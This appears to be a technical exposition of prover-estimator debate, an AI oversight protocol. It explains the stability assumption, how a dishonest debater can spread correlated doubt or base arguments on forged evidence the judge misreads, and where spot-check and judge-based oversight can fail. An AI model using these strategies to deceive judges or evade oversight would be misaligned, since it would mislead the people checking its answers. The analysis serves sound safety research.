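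Kenton and colleagues trained much larger models to debate, and the training did improve the debater's answers. They had to stabilize the training, partly by cutting the learning rate to a quarter, and they averaged eight votes from the judge to reduce noise in its rulings. But their debates had no claim tree and no probabilities. The result makes it more plausible that larger models could learn from a prover-estimator debate, but it doesn't show that they would learn to give good estimates.

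For practical experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having both models read an argument step by step and judge whether each claim is true. The probability that a model assigns to the word "true" would serve as its estimate, so it would not have to state one. Comparing the two models' estimates would show where they disagree.

Guan and Hou propose starting with the judge, using leaf claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, until its rulings are consistent enough to learn from. They would then select well-formed subclaims and train the estimator on them before training it against a prover that is also learning. They would run tests with deep trees and hidden flaws last, once both models can play the game.

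## The stability assumption and what it excludes

In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Bob can also use vague doubt against an honest Alice. Suppose she defends a true claim with ten subclaims, all of which are necessary and true. Bob says that the main claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is wrong, but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. His estimates are consistent with one another, and each subclaim's estimate is only ten points too low, so Alice gains little by correcting any of them.

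Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an honest Alice has a stable argument. In a stable argument, small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim they support. UK AISI makes the same assumption in its safety case sketch.

### How to measure stability

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the claim they support is wrong with probability at most ρε. In Alice's ten-part argument, Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being wrong and the main claim a 100% chance, so ρ is 10.

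For an argument that counts votes, ρ is the number of subclaims that support the right answer divided by the number of those that would have to fail to overturn it. For example, an argument might claim that most of nine studies found that a drug works, based on six that did. Two of those six would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. A proof with nine necessary steps fails if any one of them fails, so its ρ is 9 ÷ 1 = 9.

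The division gives the highest probability of a wrong majority that Bob can claim when each study is wrong with probability ε. He can reach it by sorting the six positive studies into three pairs and saying that each pair fails together with probability ε, and that no two pairs fail at once. Each study is then wrong with probability ε, but the majority is wrong with probability 3ε. He can't do better, because the six studies' failure probabilities add up to 6ε and overturning the majority takes at least two failures.

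| Argument | Supporting subclaims | Failures that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources agree; any one is enough | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three sources agree; two are enough | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Majority of 9 studies, 6 positive | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 positive | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Proof with 9 necessary steps | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 positive | 50 | 1 | 50 |

The three-source argument about the bridge's weight limit has a ρ of 1.5. The two rows about 99 papers show that stability depends on the facts as well as the form of the argument. An argument that most of the papers support a claim is sturdy if 66 of them do and very fragile if only 50 do.

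Complexity theorists had already named this number the fractional block sensitivity. Scientists who combine studies often run a simpler test of the same kind, dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. If the conclusion depends on a majority of studies being positive, six positive results out of nine pass the test, because dropping one still leaves at least five out of eight. Fifty out of 99 fail, because dropping a positive result leaves 49 out of 98, which is not a majority.

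### The error in the preprint

Bob gives his estimates one after another, and each may depend on how the earlier subclaims turned out. In their 2025 preprint, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability using these conditional probabilities, and counted Bob's errors as small only if every estimate was close to the true value. The July 2026 version instead uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance that each subclaim is true, regardless of how the others turn out.

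The difference matters when Bob's doubts are correlated. If he doubts each of the six positive studies by 10% and treats them as independent, at least two fail about 11% of the time. If he pairs them up, two fail together 30% of the time, although he still gives each study 90% overall. Once one study in a pair has failed, Bob gives its partner a probability of zero. That is very far from the truth, so the preprint's definition didn't cover this strategy, but the rules don't stop Bob from using it.

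The preprint also required errors to shrink on the way up the tree. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in their post that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. No argument can meet that standard under the corrected definition, because Bob can always say that all the subclaims fail together 10% of the time, and then the main claim fails at least that often. So ρ is at least 1 for a claim that depends on its subclaims, and at most the number of subclaims.

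### Why an honest prover needs stability

An honest Alice answers truthfully, always bets that Bob's estimate should move towards the truth, and sends the debate to the subclaim where his marginal probability is furthest off. If Bob is honest too, she earns only the first stake, 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. The completeness proof shows that Bob can't reduce her earnings below this amount by lying.

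Take a debate with two splits. Let E₃ be the error in Bob's estimate for the main claim, E₂ the largest error in his estimates after the first split, and E₁ the largest after the second. Alice can then expect at least the following amounts:

- (1 − E₃)/ρ³ from the first draw, because Bob's error makes the draw disagree with her answer that often.
- (E₃ − ρE₂)/ρ² after the first split. She is betting against an error of E₃, and stability limits the error in the new draw to ρE₂.
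- (E₂ − ρE₁)/ρ after the second split, for the same reason.
- E₁ from the judge's check, where the stake is 1.

When these are added up, E₂ and E₁ cancel out. The total is 1/ρ³ + E₃ × (1/ρ² − 1/ρ³), and the second term can't be negative because ρ is at least 1. Each time Bob puts off paying for a lie, he pays for it at the next stake, which is larger by exactly the factor by which his error could have shrunk. The same cancellation works for any number of splits. (The printed proof has the wrong sign and index on the term for the judge's check, but its result is correct.)

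In the bridge debate, with stakes of 4, 6 and 9 points, the formula gives Alice at least 4 + 2E, where E is the error in Bob's first estimate. If he starts at 30%, E is 0.7 and she can expect at least 5.4 points. Bob can limit her to 5.4 by admitting the truth about all three sources immediately afterwards, but she would have got only 4 if his first estimate had been honest.

Now suppose the weight limit is 40 only if all three sources say so, which they do, and the stakes stay the same. Bob gives the main claim 0% and says that exactly one source disagrees, so he gives each source 67%. Alice earns nothing from either draw and 9 × ⅓ = 3 points from the judge's check. Bob has saved a point by lying, and Alice's reward no longer shows that she is truthful, because she could also earn 3 points if she gave false answers to a quarter of the questions.

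The judge could restore Bob's incentive to be honest by setting ρ to 3, which would make the stakes 1, 3 and 9. Bob would still lose 3 points for the same lie, but only 1 for being honest. However, the reward for a truthful answer would fall from four ninths of the final stake to one ninth.

This guarantee holds even if Bob has unlimited computation, but it requires Alice to know the right answer to every subclaim in her argument, a condition called provability by the debater. If she has a stable argument for 95% of questions, and can answer every subclaim for 95% of questions, the theorem covers at least 90%.

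### Why soundness does not depend on it

Stability limits what a lying Bob can do to a truthful Alice. When Alice lies, Bob can defend himself by giving estimates that she can't tell from the truth, however fragile her argument is. So a developer who overestimates how stable arguments are will lose some true answers, but won't raise the limit on the reward for false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for debate to be useful, not for it to be safe.

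Unstable arguments still weaken the training signal by shrinking the differences in reward. The gap in reward between an Alice who always tells the truth and one who always lies is about 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake. In a tree with nine subclaims per claim and four levels, a ρ of 3 makes the gap 1/243. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 9 and the gap is 1/59,049. The tree has 6,561 leaves, so an opponent who chose a path at random in an ordinary recursive debate would find a single false leaf once in 6,561 debates. When every subclaim is necessary, the estimator's probabilities therefore give training no stronger a signal than choosing paths at random does.

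The gap shrinks with every level, which favours wide, shallow trees. Sturdy arguments also need spare subclaims, so that some can fail without changing the result. But Bob's strategy has to cover every combination of true and false subclaims, and the proven limit on his computation includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. Here are three trees with the same 6,561 leaves and the same ρ of 3:

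| Subclaims per claim | Levels | First stake | 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, all necessary | 8 | 1/19,683 | 512 |
| 9, majority vote, 6 true | 4 | 1/243 | about 134 million |
| 81, majority vote, 60 true | 2 | 1/27 | about 10⁷³ |

The widest tree has by far the strongest reward, but the theorem can't guarantee a Bob that anyone could run. With the narrowest tree, Bob's computation is manageable, but the reward would be hard to detect. Wider trees would become practical if a trained model could estimate well with much less computation.

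### The dispute between Barnes and Irving

Barnes admired the mathematics in the 2025 preprint but called its title, which implies that the protocol avoids obfuscation, "a bit misleading". Barnes thinks the protocol doesn't solve the physics examples in Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post.

The honest claim trees from those experiments suggest why. Suppose an argument depends on all 30 of its points. Bob can assign a probability of 0% to the conclusion and about 97% to each point. Alice can then profit only from the judge's check. She can gain about 3% of the stake there, and only if the judge accepts true points more than 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the judges in the physics debates could make such fine distinctions.

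In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the preprint's definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows these arguments, with ρ equal to the number of necessary steps. But the reward for them is so small that Barnes's objection still applies to the resources these arguments require.

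Barnes also thought stability was the wrong thing to look at by itself. A debater can often make an argument longer and more stable by adding evidence, or shorter and more fragile by removing it. For Barnes, what matters is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest.

Irving replied that an honest debater needs stability, compactness and provability by the debater together. He added provability because mathematicians can otherwise produce stability by a trick. Suppose an argument rests on 2³⁰⁰ yes-or-no answers, any one of which could overturn it. An algebraic method like Shamir's can replace them with new questions, each of which mixes all the original answers together. One wrong original answer then changes nearly every new answer, so almost any new question gives evidence of the mistake. However, a debater may have to combine about 10⁹⁰ original answers to work out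 one new answer. The new argument is very stable, but Alice can't use it because she can't answer its questions.

Barnes and Irving largely agree about what the theorem requires but leave open how many important questions meet those requirements. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Pfau expects language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to questions that are harder to check, such as which experiment to run next. He therefore thinks debate's practical value depends on whether it can make this transfer more reliable without using too many resources.

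### Independent evidence

In 1956, John von Neumann published a method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts by having several parts do the same job and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same idea in their preprint to prove that a debater can make a fragile argument stable, by the preprint's definition, if there are enough independent pieces of evidence for each answer the judge has to give. The number needed for each answer multiplies with every level of the tree.

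Suppose each piece of evidence is right two thirds of the time. A majority of nine independent pieces is right about 86% of the time, and a majority of 99 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if all 99 come from the same press release, the majority is still right only two thirds of the time.

Stability generally matters only for completeness, but there is an exception because the debate's rules don't check that the evidence is independent. Once votes have replaced the original questions, the debate establishes which answer most of the evidence supports. If the pieces of evidence share a mistake, a false answer can win. The judge therefore has to decide whether the pieces are independent, and also whether people's uncertainty about them has a common cause. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given just three pieces of evidence could judge this accurately. Pfau found it unclear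 what would count as independent evidence for questions of research taste, such as which proof a textbook would use.

Voting also helps less under the corrected definition than it did in the preprint. If each of the nine necessary steps in the proof has three lines of evidence, two of which are enough, there are 27 supporting subclaims. Two failures in the same step overturn the proof, so ρ rises from 9 to 27 ÷ 2 = 13.5. If Bob falsely claims that two lines of evidence for a step always fail together, Alice can't win anything by betting against him, even if she knows the claim is false, because she can bet on only one subclaim at a time.

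Extra evidence lowers ρ when it replaces a chain of steps rather than supporting each step. If Alice had to work out the bridge's weight limit from nine engineering calculations, all of them necessary, ρ would be 9. If she instead had three sources that each state the limit, ρ would be 1.5.

### Sending mathematics to a proof checker

Mathematical arguments usually depend on every step, so voting will not make them stable. The debaters could instead send mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. A nine-step proof then becomes a single leaf claim that Lean checks, so Bob cannot spread his doubt over the steps. If he gives the theorem 0% and Lean accepts the proof, he loses the full stake on that leaf instead of a ninth of it.

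This only helps with subclaims that the debaters can state formally, and Alice still has to find the proof. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim. If the formal statement has the wrong thickness for the steel, a valid proof that a bridge's beams can carry 40 tonnes doesn't show that the real beams can.

### Robustness in the rewinding protocol

In the October 2026 method of Guan and colleagues, a checker questions a single AI system and can return it to an earlier saved state. This method also depends on arguments that still hold despite small errors. Guan and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers change.

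Robustness protects this method's soundness, unlike stability, which protects completeness in prover-estimator debate. The checker has no honest opponent to point out a lie, and its random spot checks are likely to catch a lie only if the result is robust. A developer who wrongly assumes robustness may therefore accept false answers.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, the median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32. A liar would have had to falsify nearly a third of the answers, so about 76 checks could reduce the chance of missing the lie to roughly one in a trillion. But Guan and colleagues chose images whose smallest computation had a robustness of at least one eighth. The computation was only a majority vote over random glimpses of an image, and they note that the checker could have estimated its result without an AI system by sampling about as many glimpses. The experiment shows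 that the method is efficient when a computation is robust, but it gives no evidence about how often real arguments are robust.

An argument can also be fairly stable at every level without being robust overall. In the tree of nine-way majority votes with a ρ of 3, overturning a claim takes two false subclaims. Overturning the top claim through four levels takes 2⁴ = 16 false leaves out of 6,561, or about 0.24%. A checker would have to test about a quarter of the leaves to have a 99% chance of finding one of the 16. Prover-estimator debate can use a tree like this, though the reward has to be small, while random spot checks lose most of their advantage.

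### How leaf errors spread upward

The calculation that limits Bob's errors also applies to the judge's. Suppose the judge has a 0.5% chance of ruling wrongly on each leaf claim, and ρ is 3 throughout the tree. The probability of error can then triple at each level up the tree and reach 40.5% after four levels. If every claim needs all nine of its subclaims, the probability can reach 40.5% after two levels.

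These are worst cases, which arise when the judge's mistakes are correlated. Overturning the top of the four-level tree with only 16 wrong leaves requires those particular leaves to go wrong together, perhaps because they all depend on one faulty database. Independent mistakes would mostly cancel out. If the judge errs independently on 0.5% of leaves and six of every nine subclaims are true, the chance that two or more of the six fail is about one in 2,700 at the first level and one in half a million at the next. Independence doesn't help with a chain of necessary steps. If 6,561 leaves must all be right, a judge with the same error rate will almost certainly reject a true claim somewhere.

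Stability therefore limits the harm from rare errors but gives no useful limit when errors are common. If the judge can't tell whether a sealed letter says 40 or 60 and guesses, the error rate for that leaf is 50%. With a ρ of 3, the limit on the error in the claim above it is 150%, which rules nothing out. If the judge is reliably wrong about a kind of claim, the error rate is 100% and the limit rises to 300%.

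A vote can still give the right result with a few such leaves. If six of nine studies are positive and the judge always misreads one of the six, the other five still make a majority, though misreading two would overturn it. But a dishonest Alice chooses her own subclaims, so she can base all nine on the kind of evidence the judge misreads. If the judge accepts her forged documents about the bridge, her argument that the limit is 40 tonnes has the same ρ, 1.5, as it would if they were genuine.
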